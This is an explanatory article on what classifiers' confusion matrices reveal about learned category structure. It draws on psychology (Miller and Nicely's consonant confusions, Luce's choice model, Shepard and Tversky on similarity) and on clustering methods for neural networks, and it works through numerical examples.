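# What a classifier's mistakes reveal about the categories it has learned

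## What is a confusion matrix, and what might it show about learned categories?

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. It can be a program that sorts photographs into cats, dogs, cars and trucks, or a person in an experiment who hears a syllable over a noisy line and writes down which of sixteen it was. A classifier's mistakes are rarely spread evenly across the wrong classes. For example, a photograph of a cat is usually far more likely to be labelled "dog" than "truck". A confusion is an error described by both the true class and the wrong class that the classifier chose. A confusion matrix is a table that counts how often each true class received each predicted class, with the true classes as rows and the predicted classes as columns (some authors swap the two). Correct answers lie on the diagonal and errors lie off it.

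Engineers use the confusion matrix to see which classes a system mixes up. Psychologists, and later machine-learning researchers, have gone further and taken the pattern of mistakes as evidence of how a person or a network groups categories internally.

### From an image to a class

Most of the classifiers discussed below are neural networks for images. Such a network is a stack of layers, each of which computes a new list of numbers from the list it receives and passes it to the next layer. The first list is the image's pixel values. The numbers a layer outputs are its activations, and the vector of activations that an input produces at a layer is the input's representation at that layer. We can picture the representation as a point in a space with very many dimensions. Two images are similar at that layer if their points are close together.

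The last-layer representation is the one from which the network computes its class scores. Call it *h*. For each class *k* the network has a weight vector *w_k* and a constant *b_k*, both fixed during training, and the score is *z_k = w_k · h + b_k*. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

*p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)*

Scores of 4, 3, 0 and −1 for cat, dog, car and truck become probabilities of about 0.72, 0.26, 0.01 and 0.005. The network's answer is the class with the highest probability, here "cat". The four probabilities, called soft probabilities, also show that dog is a clear second. A confusion matrix records only the true class and the network's answer, so if the image does show a cat, the matrix adds one to the cat–cat cell and omits how close dog came.

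Training adjusts the weights until the network gives high probability to the right class on a large set of labelled images. Usually, the penalty for an image depends only on the probability of its true class, so calling a cat a truck is penalised no more than calling it a dog. If the errors still fall into groups, the grouping has another source, possibly the arrangement of the classes in the network's representation. Researchers often measure that arrangement by the distances between class means, where a class mean is the average representation of all inputs of one class.

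### A matrix with four classes

Suppose that a network of this kind classifies 400 images that it did not meet in training, 100 from each class, with these results:

| True class | cat | dog | car | truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 80 | 16 | 3 | 1 |
| dog | 12 | 85 | 1 | 2 |
| car | 1 | 1 | 88 | 10 |
| truck | 2 | 0 | 18 | 80 |

Each row sums to 100, so the counts are also percentages. When classes have unequal numbers of images, researchers commonly divide each row by its total. *CIFAR10 to Compare Visual Recognition Performance between Deep Neural Networks and Humans* (2018) presents its matrices for people and for networks this way.

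The diagonal adds up to 333, an accuracy of 83%. The classifier mislabeled the other 67 images. In 56 of these errors (16 + 12 + 10 + 18), or 84%, it confused one animal with the other or one vehicle with the other. Each image has three possible wrong classes, only one of which is in the same group, so if the errors were spread evenly over the wrong classes, a third of them, or about 22, would stay within the group.

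Accuracy doesn't show which wrong class a network chose. Suppose a second network has the same diagonal, 80, 85, 88 and 80, but mistakes cats and dogs only for vehicles, and cars and trucks only for animals. Both networks have 83% accuracy overall and the same accuracy on each class. But if we merge cat with dog and car with truck, counting any answer within the right pair as correct, the first network's accuracy rises to 97% (389 out of 400), while the second's stays at 83%.

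A confusion group is a set of classes that the classifier confuses with one another more than with classes outside the set. In this matrix, {cat, dog} and {car, truck} are both confusion groups. They are easy to see only because the columns are in a helpful order. If the order were cat, car, dog, truck, the same counts would look scattered. *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* (2017) states the general principle that a good ordering gathers most of the confusion into blocks along the diagonal, each corresponding to a group of similar classes. With a thousand classes the matrix has a million cells, so clustering algorithms are used to find the order.

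The grouping does not explain an asymmetry in the table. The network labeled 18 trucks as cars but only 10 cars as trucks, and it answered "car" 110 times although there were only 100 cars. If errors depended only on how similar two classes are, we would expect about as many in each direction. The extra "car" answers may come from response bias, a tendency to choose a class often whatever the input. Psychologists separate this bias from similarity with a formula called the similarity-choice model.

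### Three structures that are easy to run together

Category structure means which classes are close to each other, which form groups, and which groups contain others. The phrase can apply to the world, to a network's representation or to its errors, and much imprecise talk about what networks have learned comes from confusing the three.

ImageNet, a standard collection of more than 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes, takes its classes from WordNet, a hand-built hierarchy of English words. *Neo* (2021), which presents a tool for browsing large confusion matrices, points out that most work nevertheless treats these classes as a flat list. A superclass is a broader class defined by people, such as "animal", that contains several of the classifier's classes. In *Computing Class Hierarchies from Classifiers*, Kang and Lin (2021) contrast hand-built hierarchies with one they compute from a classifier's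 confusion matrix alone. The two could agree closely, which would be interesting, but they are separate hierarchies with different origins.

A network's confusions do not always match a predefined class hierarchy. *Neo* arranged the errors of a network trained on ImageNet by the WordNet hierarchy and found that, among landscapes, the network confused related classes that WordNet places in different branches. Superclasses are therefore a poor substitute for examining the errors directly.

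The structure in the representation is harder to infer, because the matrix contains no activations. Its counts alone don't establish that the four-class network "has learned the concept of an animal". That claim is about what happens inside the network, and the word "animal" comes from the people reading the table. A network that relied mainly on backgrounds (sofas and lawns for the pets, roads for the vehicles) might produce the same 67 errors. Its representation would also place cats near dogs, but mainly because they appear against similar backgrounds.

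### Consonants in noise

The reasoning began with human listeners. Speech engineers of the 1950s rated a communication line by its articulation score, the percentage of words that listeners heard correctly. Miller and Nicely (1955), in *An Analysis of Perceptual Confusions Among Some English Consonants*, objected that this score treats all errors as equivalent, although listeners' mistakes are often far from random. Nobody had collected the detailed data, mainly because doing so required giving every sound many chances to be mistaken for every other.

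Their crew was five women. One read out nonsense syllables, each made of one of 16 consonants followed by the vowel of "father", and the other four wrote down what they heard, guessing if necessary. There were 17 conditions, which differed in the level of background noise and in which frequencies a filter removed, with 4,000 responses in each. Miller and Nicely called the resulting tables "confusion matrices". A smaller test with six consonants, in heavy noise, gave this one (in percentages of each row, rounded):

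| Spoken | p | t | k | b | d | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 37 | 18 | 36 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| t | 25 | 34 | 35 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| k | 27 | 28 | 40 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| b | 4 | 3 | 3 | 68 | 14 | 8 |
| d | 1 | 1 | 1 | 13 | 53 | 31 |
| g | 1 | 4 | 3 | 15 | 48 | 31 |

The listeners identified only 44.1% of the consonants correctly, and they heard *g* as *d* more often than as *g*. If we count *p* and *k* as one category and *d* and *g* as another, the score rises to 68.3%. If we merge all of *p, t, k* and all of *b, d, g*, it reaches 93.65%. The listeners could almost always tell whether a consonant was voiced, meaning that the speaker's vocal cords vibrate during the sound, even though they usually could not tell which consonant it was.

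The full analysis uses five features: voicing; nasality; affrication, the friction noise in sounds like *f* and *s*; duration; and place of articulation, which is where in the mouth the speaker narrows the passage. Miller and Nicely took these features from phonetics, then measured how much information about each one reached the listeners. Listeners could make out voicing and nasality even when the noise was 12 decibels stronger than the speech, but place was hard to make out until the speech was about 6 decibels stronger than the noise. The features fitted the errors well, but because they were chosen in advance, this doesn't show that listeners hear in terms of exactly these five. Miller and Nicely themselves thought place was the least satisfactory of the set.

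They did, however, test the description by using it to make a prediction. If a filter removes everything above 1,000 hertz, place and duration are effectively gone, and by their account the 16 consonants should collapse into five distinguishable ones. They rewrote passages of English using only *t, s, d, z* and *n* in place of all 16. The result sounded like a marked dialect or a speech defect over a good line, but like normal speech through the filter. They report this as a demonstration, without numbers, but I think it is a more demanding check than a well-fitting table, since the prediction could easily have failed.

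When the filter removed low frequencies instead of high ones, the errors scattered almost at random over the matrix. The groups nearly vanished, even though the consonants were the same and the listeners presumably knew as much about English as before. Miller and Nicely concluded that removing low frequencies makes the consonants inaudible, while removing high ones leaves them audible but alike. A matrix without groups therefore doesn't prove that the listener lacks them. The exact figures are not constants of human hearing either. In *50 Years Late*, Lovitt and Allen repeated part of the noise experiment with data from 2005 and found that the amount of information getting through for each feature differed significantly from the original results.

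### Who said what

Social psychologists have used the same logic to study categories that people may not want to admit using. The test goes back to *Categorical and contextual bases of person memory and stereotyping* (Taylor, Fiske and colleagues, 1978), in which students were shown discussions among small groups of mixed sex or mixed race. *Can race really be erased?* (Voorspoels, Bartlema and Vanpaemel, 2014) describes a version in which participants watch an argument between two basketball teams. They see 24 statements made by eight men, each next to a photograph of the speaker. After spending a minute recalling American states and capitals, they take a surprise test in which they must match every statement to its speaker. They get many wrong, and if they have sorted the men by team, they should tend to mistakenly credit a statement to a teammate of the real speaker.

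Here too the counts need a baseline, because each team has two black and two white players. A participant who picks the wrong man can choose only one who shares both the speaker's team and his race, but two in each of the other three combinations. Voorspoels and colleagues therefore halve the counts for those three before comparing same-team with other-team errors, so that a score of zero means no grouping by team. Shirt colour changed how the errors grouped the men. Among 463 participants, the average team score was 0.50 when all the men wore the same shirt and 3.50 when shirt colour marked the team. The score for race fell from 1.77 to 1.24, a smaller drop than in the experiments they were replicating.

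Leaving out the baseline can change what a result seems to mean. In *Who Do We Remember?*, Chaudhuri, Bobrow and Chatterjee (2026) used eight faces that differed in sex, race and the presence of a scar. They scored each feature as the share of errors within the category minus the share between categories, without correcting for chance. Three of the seven wrong faces share any given feature with the speaker and four do not, so random guessing scores −0.14 rather than zero. Their result for sex, 0.29, is clear with or without the correction. Race, at −0.04, shows a modest positive effect relative to −0.14, though it looks like no grouping when compared with zero. The −0.17 for scars, which they suggest may reflect contrast or avoidance, is close to what guessing would give.

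The errors in this test also depend on several mental processes. Pietraszewski, Cosmides and Tooby (2014), in *The Content of Our Cooperation, Not the Color of Our Skin*, note that a participant who registered the speakers' sex but did not use it as a cue at recall would make the same random errors as one who never registered it. Klauer and Wegener (1998), in *Unraveling social categorization in the "Who said what?" paradigm*, needed a model with memory for statements, memory for persons, memory for categories and three kinds of guessing to account for the errors, although the test is meant to measure only one of these.

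### From listeners to networks

Researchers can show the same pictures to people and an image network, then compare the two confusion matrices cell by cell. *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017) did this with colour photographs. People mostly confused categories that are close in looks and meaning, notably bears, cats and dogs, and the matrix of VGG-16, a widely used image network, was very similar to theirs in most cells. Given such a match, it is natural to interpret the network's errors as psychologists interpret a listener's, and to infer that when a classifier confuses certain classes with one another more than with the rest, its internal representation holds those classes close together.

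## Why would a mistake carry information about how categories are represented?

The step from a table of errors to the arrangement of classes inside a network rests on four claims:

1. Errors fall unevenly over the wrong classes.
2. A network mistakes an input for a class whose region in the last layer lies near it.
3. Classes lie near each other in the last layer because they share features.
4. Shared features amount to category structure.

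In *Perceptual similarity and clustering in braille letter recognition*, people decided whether two braille letters were the same. The paper treats accuracy on each pair as information about "representational overlap in perceptual space", then uses a clustering algorithm to group the letters based on these results.

We can examine the claim about regions exactly in a neural network, because we know the formula that turns a representation into an answer. We need other evidence for the claims about features and categories.

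### Uneven errors

The errors in the four-class matrix of cats, dogs, cars and trucks are very uneven, since most of them confuse one animal with the other or one vehicle with the other. But errors can also be uneven because a network has a default answer. Suppose a network recognises 80 of the 100 cats, 80 of the 100 dogs and 80 of the 100 trucks, and answers "car" whenever it has no good match. Its errors are as uneven as possible, with all 60 in the "car" column, but they don't show whether cats are closer to dogs or to trucks.

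So the errors must still look uneven after we correct for how often the network gives each answer. Psychologists built such a correction into their theory of confusions, and it is easier to follow once we have seen how a network makes an error.

### What "near" means in the last layer

Softmax gives class *j* the probability *exp(z_j)* divided by a sum over all classes. If we divide the probability of one class by that of another, the sum cancels and leaves *exp(z_j − z_k)*. Taking logarithms and writing out the scores gives

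*log(p_j / p_k) = h · (w_j − w_k) + (b_j − b_k)*

The representation *h* therefore affects the choice between two classes only through its dot product with *w_j − w_k*, the difference between their weight vectors. The remaining term is a difference of two constants. The classes tie where the right-hand side is zero. These points form a straight line in two dimensions and a flat surface in more, always at right angles to *w_j − w_k*. The distance from *h* to this boundary is the absolute value of the log ratio divided by the length of *w_j − w_k*.

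Suppose a toy network's last layer has only two numbers, the weight vectors are (2, 1) for cat, (2, −1) for dog, (−2, 1) for car and (−2, −1) for truck, and every constant is 1.5. An image with *h* = (1, 0.5) then gets the same scores as in the earlier softmax example, 4, 3, 0 and −1, with a probability of 0.26 for dog. The cat and dog vectors differ by (0, 2), so the log ratio is 1 and the dog boundary is 0.5 away. The cat and car vectors differ by (4, 0), so the log ratio is 4 and the car boundary is 1 away. If the second number in *h* drops by 0.6, the answer changes to "dog", but the first number has to drop by more than 1 before car scores higher than cat.

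If a network labels a cat image "dog", that image is near the dog category almost by definition, because the network gives that label to any image inside its dog region. The claim about nearness is informative only if it means that cats in general lie close to the dog region, and that misclassified cats tend to cross the nearest border.

Even then, errors depend on how "close" two classes are along the directions that the network uses to decide, not on the ordinary distance between class means. If the toy network gets a third number that is 10 higher for dogs than for cats, and all four classes weigh it equally, the cat and dog means move much further apart. But for any given input, the third number adds the same amount to every class's score, so the network's answers and the confusion matrix stay the same.

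### Where the variation comes from

A trained network of this kind is deterministic, so the same image always produces the same representation and the same answer. Miller and Nicely's listeners, by contrast, could hear a *p* as *p* on one trial and as *k* on the next. When the matrix shows that the network labeled 16% of cats as dogs, that figure refers to 16 particular photographs, and running the test again would return the same 16. Similarly, a probability of 0.26 for "dog" does not mean that the network would answer "dog" to that photograph on one try in four.

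The errors come from variation among the inputs. One cat is curled up, another is half behind a chair, and their representations land at different points around the class mean. Suppose that we look only along the direction that separates two classes, that the points of each class follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution, and that the boundary is halfway between the means. The share of each class that lands on the wrong side is then easy to calculate:

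| Distance between means | Spread within each class (standard deviation) | Boundary, in spreads from the mean | Share misread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 2.3% |
| 6 | 1 | 3 | 0.13% |
| 6 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.3% |

Moving the means from 4 to 6 apart cuts the confusions by a factor of about 17, and widening the spread from 1 to 1.5 then returns them to their original level. The error rate depends only on the ratio of distance to spread, so a high rate can mean either that two classes have similar means or that their means are far apart but their members vary a lot. The confusion matrix alone can't distinguish these cases. Dog breeds vary more than fire engine models, for example, and some classes may appear in many confusions only because their members vary more.

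The position of the boundary also affects the errors. With means 4 apart and a spread of 1, moving the boundary half a unit towards the cats makes the network label 6.7% of cats as dogs, but only 0.6% of dogs as cats. This move changes one of the constants and leaves the representations as they were, yet it makes the error rates lopsided, much like the 18 trucks labelled "car" against 10 cars labelled "truck".

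### Separating similarity from response bias

The psychologists' remedy is the similarity-choice model. Nosofsky (1985), in *Luce's choice model and Thurstone's categorical judgment model compared*, takes its formula from work that the mathematical psychologist Duncan Luce published in 1963:

*P(j given i) = B_j s_ij / Σ_k B_k s_ik*

Here *s_ij* is the similarity of classes *i* and *j*, and *B_j* is the response bias towards answer *j* (a capital, to distinguish it from the constant *b_j* in a network's scores). Similarity is symmetric, so *s_ij = s_ji*, and every class has a similarity of 1 to itself. The chance of labelling a truck "car" thus grows with the similarity of the two classes and with the classifier's overall bias towards "car".

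We can recover both quantities from four cells of the matrix. Divide each error rate by the accuracy on the same row. For trucks called cars this gives 0.18 / 0.80 = 0.225, which in the model equals the similarity times *B_car / B_truck*. For cars called trucks it gives 0.10 / 0.88 = 0.114, which equals the similarity times *B_truck / B_car*. If we multiply the two numbers, the biases cancel, and the square root of the product is the similarity:

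*s_ij = √( p_ij p_ji / (p_ii p_jj) )*

In the four-class matrix this comes to 0.168 for cat and dog, 0.160 for car and truck, and 0.021 for cat and car. If we divide the two numbers instead, the similarity cancels and the square root of the result is the ratio of the biases, 1.41 in favour of "car". On this account, cars and trucks are about as alike as cats and dogs, and the uneven counts come from a bias towards "car". The small values are less reliable. The 0.021 depends on only four photographs, and because the network called no truck a dog, the formula makes the similarity of dogs and trucks exactly zero, however many dogs it called trucks. With more data, or a model fitted to the whole table at once, that estimate would almost certainly be above zero.

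For Miller and Nicely's six-consonant table, the formula gives a similarity of 0.95 for *d* and *g*, 0.81 for *p* and *k*, and only 0.08 for *p* and *b*, which differ in voicing. It also gives a bias of 1.6 towards *d* over *g*. Because *d* and *g* are so nearly indistinguishable, this moderate bias is enough to explain why the listeners heard *g* as *d* more often than as *g*.

The best way to check whether the model separates bias from similarity is to change one of them on purpose. Nosofsky reanalysed an experiment by Diana Kornbrot in which two listeners identified eight sounds by loudness, once under neutral conditions and once with payoffs. According to Johannesson's *Modelling Asymmetric Similarity with Prominence* (1997), the payoffs encouraged them to underestimate loudness. Nosofsky estimated the sounds' positions along a line together with the listeners' biases toward each answer.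 For one listener, the largest bias was 1.6 times the smallest under neutral conditions and 53 times with payoffs, when the quietest answer was the most favoured. The distance from the quietest sound to the loudest grew by only a quarter. For the other listener, the ratio of biases rose from 1.3 to 99, while the distance grew by 18%. The change in motive showed up mostly as bias, as one would hope, although there were only two listeners and the positions did move somewhat.

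A simpler treatment is to average the two directions. *Modelling normal and impaired letter recognition* does this for a network that reads distorted capital letters, where the confusion value for E and F is the mean of the values for E read as F and F read as E. Averaging makes the table symmetric but doesn't remove the bias, because a letter that the network names too readily raises the average of every pair it belongs to.

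### Similarity as distance

So far *s_ij* is only a number that fits the errors. Roger Shepard proposed that it measures closeness in a mental space. In *Stimulus and Response Generalization* (1957), he assumed that the probability of confusing two stimuli falls exponentially with the psychological distance between them, that the probability of confusing two responses falls in the same way, and that the two kinds of confusion happen independently. As Nosofsky describes the method, one represents the stimuli as points in a space and looks for the arrangement whose distances best account for the confusions. Psychologists call this multidimensional scaling.

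The distances depend on the curve we assume. If *s = exp(−d)*, the similarities above put cat and dog 1.78 apart and cat and car 3.88 apart, which is 2.2 times as far. With a Gaussian curve, *s = exp(−d²)*, the distances are 1.34 and 1.97, which is only 1.5 times as far. Cat is closer to dog than to car under both curves, but how much closer depends partly on which curve we assume. A picture of classes as dots on a page doesn't show this.

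Kornbrot's data clearly favour the Gaussian curve. Under neutral conditions, changing from the exponential to the Gaussian lowered the chi-square statistic, a measure of misfit, from 56.9 to 35.0 for one listener and from 52.6 to 26.9 for the other. In the payoff condition, the exponential fitted poorly, with values of 289.0 and 245.5, while the Gaussian's values stayed below 33 for both listeners. Across several data sets, Nosofsky found that the exponential fitted better when people were still learning which response went with which stimulus, and the Gaussian fitted better when practised people were performing near their best.

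Shepard came to think that the exponential curve was a law. Shepard (1987), in *Toward a Universal Law of Generalization for Psychological Science*, proposes that the probability of extending a learned response from one stimulus to another decays exponentially with distance, to a good approximation, and that this follows from very general facts about natural kinds. The derivation concerns categories directly. If a bird has eaten one worm and found it good, then according to Shepard and Kannappan (1990), in *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization*, it takes the worm to lie in a "consequential" region of unknown location, size and shape. The problem is to estimate the probability that a second worm, at distance *d* from the first, lies in the same region.

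In the simplest case, the region is an interval of length *L* on a line. If the interval contains the first worm and is otherwise placed at random, the chance that it also contains the second, at distance *d*, is *1 − d/L*, or zero when *d* is larger than *L*. The bird does not know *L*, so we average over the possible lengths. If their probability density is *L exp(−L)*, the average is *exp(−d)*. Other densities give different curves, but the average always falls fastest at the start and levels off with distance, because the chance for each interval stops falling once *d* exceeds its length.

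Nosofsky (1988) held that his Gaussian results ran counter to Shepard's law. He also reported Shepard's reply that the same response can have two causes. A person may fail to tell two stimuli apart, or may see that a stimulus is new and still judge that it belongs to the same class as an old one. Shepard meant his law for the second case.

An image network fits awkwardly into this division. It receives every pixel exactly, so it does not miss a difference in the way that a listener misses one between two faint tones. When it labels a cat "dog", it extends a label learned from some pictures to a picture it has never met, which sounds like Shepard's generalization. Yet the formula in its last layer is Gaussian. The squared distance between *h* and *w_j* is *|h|² − 2 w_j · h + |w_j|²*, and if we use this to rewrite the scores, the *|h|²* term is the same for every class and drops out of softmax.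 What remains is

*p_j ∝ exp(b_j + ½|w_j|²) · exp(−½|h − w_j|²)*

This is the choice model again, with a bias for each class and a similarity that falls as a Gaussian function of the distance from the representation to that class's weight vector. The equivalence is exact, but only for the soft probabilities of a single image. A confusion matrix counts answers over many images, and those counts need not follow the same formula.

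They may follow it approximately. Kornbrot preferred an account from the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, in which each stimulus produces a normally distributed internal value and the person's answer depends on which boundaries that value falls between. This works like the cats and dogs example above, with noise in place of variation among photographs. In the example with means 4 apart, the similarity formula gives 0.023 when the boundary is halfway and 0.021 when it moves half a unit, so the shift barely changes the estimate. *Revisiting the connection between the Luce's choice rule and signal detection theory* reports, from simulations and proofs, that the two kinds of model can mimic each other very closely. It also finds that the softmax parameter changes with the structure of the task even when the stimuli stay the same. Similarities estimated from a network with ten classes may therefore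 not apply to the same classes in a network with a hundred.

### Tversky's objection

All of this assumes that similarity is symmetric. The psychologist Amos Tversky argued that it often is not. For *Features of Similarity* (1977), he asked 69 students which of two phrases they would rather use, and 66 chose "North Korea is similar to Red China" over the reverse. Other students rated 21 pairs of countries, and they rated the countries as more similar when the less prominent one came first.

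Tversky's experiment with letters is stronger evidence than these opinions about countries because it measured errors. He noted that researchers usually attribute asymmetric confusions to response bias, so he and Yoav Cohen chose a task in which nobody had to name a letter. They flashed two block letters on a noisy screen, each for about a thousandth of a second, and 32 people pressed a key for "same" or "different". One letter was a standard that the viewer knew in advance, and the other varied. In 19 of the pairs, one letter contained the other, as E contains F. On those pairs, people wrongly answered "same" on 17.1% of trials when the standard contained the varying letter, compared with 12.4% when the varying letter contained the standard. A bias toward naming certain letters cannot explain this difference, because people answered only "same" or "different".

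Tversky found a similar imbalance in an older study in which 598 people judged pairs of Morse code signals. Of 555 comparisons between signals of different length, people answered "same" more often when the shorter signal came first in 336, and more often when the longer came first in 181. This evidence is weaker because the study had no standard signal. Tversky had to assume that people compare the first signal with the second, and he based that assumption partly on the asymmetry he wanted to explain.

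In place of distances he proposed to compare sets of features. If *A* and *B* are the features of objects *a* and *b*, and *f* measures how much a set of features stands out, then in his contrast model

*S(a, b) = θ f(A and B) − α f(A only) − β f(B only)*

Shared features raise similarity and distinctive ones lower it. People attend mainly to the object they are comparing with the other, so *α* is larger than *β*. Suppose each stroke counts as one feature, with *θ* = 1, *α* = 0.8 and *β* = 0.2. F has three strokes, and E has the same three plus one more. The similarity of F to E is 3 − 0.2 = 2.8, while that of E to F is 3 − 0.8 = 2.2.

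Verguts, Ameel and Storms later added feature matching to an established geometric model of category learning. The new version accounted better for data in which some objects lacked a feature, and did at least as well on a set with no features missing. It is therefore open to question whether people's representations are geometric. A network's representations really are points in a space, and the distances between them are symmetric, so for networks Tversky's objection instead threatens the inference from errors back to distances.

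The main reply is that most asymmetry belongs to single items and not to pairs. Johannesson summarises the version that Nosofsky published in 1991, which uses a general model with a symmetric similarity for each pair and separate bias terms for the two objects. Nosofsky pointed out that Tversky's model is closely related to it, and a line of algebra shows how. If the measure *f* simply adds up over features, then *f(A only)* is *f(A) − f(A and B)*, and likewise for *B*. Substituting gives

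*S(a, b) = (θ + α + β) f(A and B) − α f(A) − β f(B)*

The only term that involves both objects is now symmetric. In the example, E and F share the same three strokes whichever letter is compared to the other, and the whole difference between 2.8 and 2.2 comes from E having more strokes than F. Tversky is right that the asymmetry need not be a preference for certain answers, but we can still subtract it class by class and keep a symmetric similarity.

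A class's bias term in a fitted model could reflect a readiness to give that answer, a difference in spread between the classes, or a difference in familiarity. In the example of cats and dogs with means 4 apart and the boundary halfway, if the dogs have a spread of 2 while the cats keep a spread of 1, the network calls 15.9% of dogs cats and 2.3% of cats dogs. Fitting the choice model would give a bias of 2.8 towards "cat", though the network is no readier to give that answer and the dogs just vary more. Familiarity can have a comparable effect in people. *Rating the similarity of simple perceptual stimuli* (2002) found that showing one member of a pair more often than the other was enough to make similarity ratings asymmetric.

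Adding bias terms can greatly improve a model's fit. Johannesson compared models on confusions among four symbols, and the average relative error fell from 0.64 for a purely symmetric model to 0.014 for the similarity-choice model. But four classes barely test the choice model, because it has nine free parameters (six similarities and three biases) and the table has only twelve independent numbers. With a thousand classes, the table would have nearly half a million more independent numbers than the model has parameters, so a good fit would be meaningful evidence for the model.

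The model can also fail. It implies quasi-symmetry, which means that for any three classes, the product of the error rates around the loop from *i* to *j* to *k* and back to *i* equals the product in the other direction. Biases attached to single classes cancel in this comparison, so they cannot explain a violation. De Soete (1984), in *On the Validity of Luce's Similarity Choice Model for Confusion Data*, tested ten published confusion matrices and concluded from systematic violations that the model does not apply universally. In Miller and Nicely's small table, the product is 0.017 around the loop from *p* to *t* to *k* and 0.025 in reverse, a difference that may be due to chance. Nosofsky (1991) also acknowledged asymmetries that bias could not describe. Since this check needs only the matrix, it makes sense to run it before using similarities from a network's errors.

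### From nearness to shared features

The toy network suggests why two classes would lie close together in the last layer. Cat and dog both give the first number a weight of 2, and car and truck both give it −2. Whatever that number responds to, perhaps fur, raises the scores of cat and dog equally. It therefore has no effect when the network chooses between cat and dog, but a large effect when it chooses between an animal and a vehicle. More generally, a feature that two classes share helps the network distinguish both from the other classes, but not from each other.

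*Stimulus Generalization and Representation in Adaptive Network Models of Category Learning* shows that shared features can also produce something close to Shepard's curve. Its network represents a pattern by its individual features and by every pair of them, so a pattern with four features has ten units, four for single features and six for pairs. Two identical patterns share all ten units, and patterns that differ in one, two, three or four features share 6, 3, 1 and 0. The overlap falls quickly at first and then more slowly, roughly as an exponential would, although the network has no built-in measure of distance.

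People's similarity judgments are related to features, but only loosely. Tversky had 48 people rate the similarity of every pair among 12 vehicles, from bus to sled, while 40 others listed each vehicle's features. The ratings correlated at 0.68 with the number of features two vehicles shared and at −0.36 with the number that only one of them had. Shared features therefore accounted for a little under half of the variation in the ratings. The ratings were also deliberate judgments about familiar vehicles, not errors.

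A feature can affect errors only if the perceiver detects it. In *Poor resolution at the back of the tongue is the bottleneck*, people identified letters from patterns of stimulation on the tongue. The upper part of each letter was at the back, where the tongue is least sensitive. When the researchers grouped letters by the shape of the lower part, 65% of the wrong answers were letters from the same group as the correct one. When they grouped them by the upper part, the figure was 54%. Letters shared features in their upper parts too, but those features had little effect on the errors.

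The same holds for a network, but it is also harder because nobody has a list of the features the network picks up. The first number in the toy network might respond to fur, or to the sofas and lawns behind the pets. Frequent confusion between two classes is fair evidence that the network represents them as similar in some way, but it does not show what the similarity is.

### From shared features to categories

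Psychologists once disputed the last claim about people, too. If a category were a set of defining features, an object would either have them all or fall outside the category, and sharing a few features with dogs would not make a cat any more of a dog. Rosch and Mervis (1975) contrasted this with the view that some natural categories have clear examples at the centre and poorer ones around them. On that view, membership is a matter of degree, and shared features bring an object closer to a category even when it does not belong there.

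People also seem to form categories by similarity when nobody tells them how. In *Unsupervised categorization as similarity-based generalization*, participants made up names for unfamiliar objects, and the probability that two objects received the same name fell exponentially with their dissimilarity. An image classifier, by contrast, uses a list of classes that people fixed beforehand. The analyst adds any larger category, such as one that joins cats with dogs, based on the similarities between classes.

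One objection is that the similarity between two things isn't fixed. *Respects for Similarity* discusses Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin's argument that it varies because the weight of each feature depends on the context and the task. This is less of a problem for a trained network, because its weights are fixed. But those weights were learned for one task. If the same network were trained on the same photographs to tell indoor scenes from outdoor ones, detecting sofas and lawns would help, while detecting fur would help little. The categories suggested by its errors would therefore be specific to that task.

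Classes can also be similar in pairs without having anything in common as a group. In Tversky's example, loosely based on William James, Jamaica resembles Cuba because they are neighbours, and Cuba resembles Russia because of its politics, but Jamaica and Russia are hardly alike. Representing similarity as distance limits how dissimilar the ends of such a chain can be, but not by much. Under Shepard's exponential curve, if A and B are as similar as cat and dog in the four-class matrix (0.168), and so are B and C, then the similarity of A and C can be as low as 0.168 × 0.168, or 0.028. Two strong confusions in a row can therefore link classes that are almost as dissimilar as cat and car, whose similarity is 0.021.

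## How are groups of categories recovered from the errors?

To find groups of categories, researchers convert the confusion matrix into a table of similarities between classes and run a clustering algorithm on it. Pairwise similarities alone don't determine where one group ends and the next begins, because a chain of confusions can link two classes that have little in common. The groups can change depending on how researchers compute the similarities and which algorithm they use. Most of these algorithms will also produce groups from any table, even one filled with random numbers.

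### Preparing the table

The usual first step is to set the diagonal of the confusion matrix, which counts correct answers, to zero. Correct answers can outnumber errors by orders of magnitude, and *Neo* points out that this imbalance grows as a network improves. An algorithm that works on the whole matrix therefore responds mostly to accuracy.

The next step is to divide each row by the number of images in its class, which turns counts into error rates. Otherwise the classes with the most test images largely determine the result, a problem that *Visualizing Classification Structure of Large-Scale Classifiers* (Alsallakh, Yan and colleagues, 2020) describes for reordered matrices. However, dividing gives the rarest classes the noisiest rows, because a single error is a rate of 20% in a class of five images but only 0.2% in a class of 500.

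Most clustering methods also need a single number for each pair of classes. The simplest is the average of the two error rates. In the four-class matrix, this is 0.14 for cat and dog, 0.14 for car and truck, 0.02 for cat and car, 0.015 for cat and truck, and 0.01 for dog and either vehicle.

Alternatively, the choice model's similarity formula removes response bias, but it gives dogs and trucks a similarity of zero, which makes the distance between them infinite. Adding a small number to every cell avoids this, but the result then depends on the number. Under Shepard's exponential curve, adding half an error puts dogs and trucks 4.3 apart, and adding a tenth puts them 5.2 apart.

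Any symmetric measure hides confusions that run one way, so *The Confusion is Real* (Fröhlich, Heinlein and colleagues, 2026) records the two directions separately. The network in that study labelled flatfish "man" but did not label men "flatfish". Averaging the two directions would have made this confusion look half as strong.

Another approach is to compare whole rows, treating two classes as similar if the network spreads its answers in the same way for both. This can easily go wrong if the diagonal is removed, because the dog row then has a zero in the dog column, and the more often the network calls cats dogs, the larger the number in that column of the cat row and the further apart the two rows are. For example, the cat row is (0, 16, 3, 1) and the dog row is (12, 0, 1, 2), which are 20.1 apart in Euclidean distance. The car row, (1, 1, 0, 10), is 17.8 from the cat row and only 13.7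 from the dog row, so a clustering algorithm would begin by joining dogs and cars.

Keeping the diagonal doesn't help much, because the rows then differ mainly in where their correct answers are. Kang and Lin tried a published method of this kind on an image network and found the resulting hierarchy hard to justify. A better comparison leaves out the columns for the two categories being compared. The distance is then 2.2 from cat to dog and 17.5 from cat to car.

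### Orders, trees and maps

Reordering is the most limited method. It assumes that the classes can be arranged in a line with similar ones next to each other, and it returns only the rearranged confusion matrix, in which the analyst looks for blocks. Four classes have 12 possible orders, counting an order and its reverse as one, but ten classes have about 1.8 million. Alsallakh and colleagues note that several orderings of a large matrix can be plausible, so a block that appears in one ordering may be missing from another.

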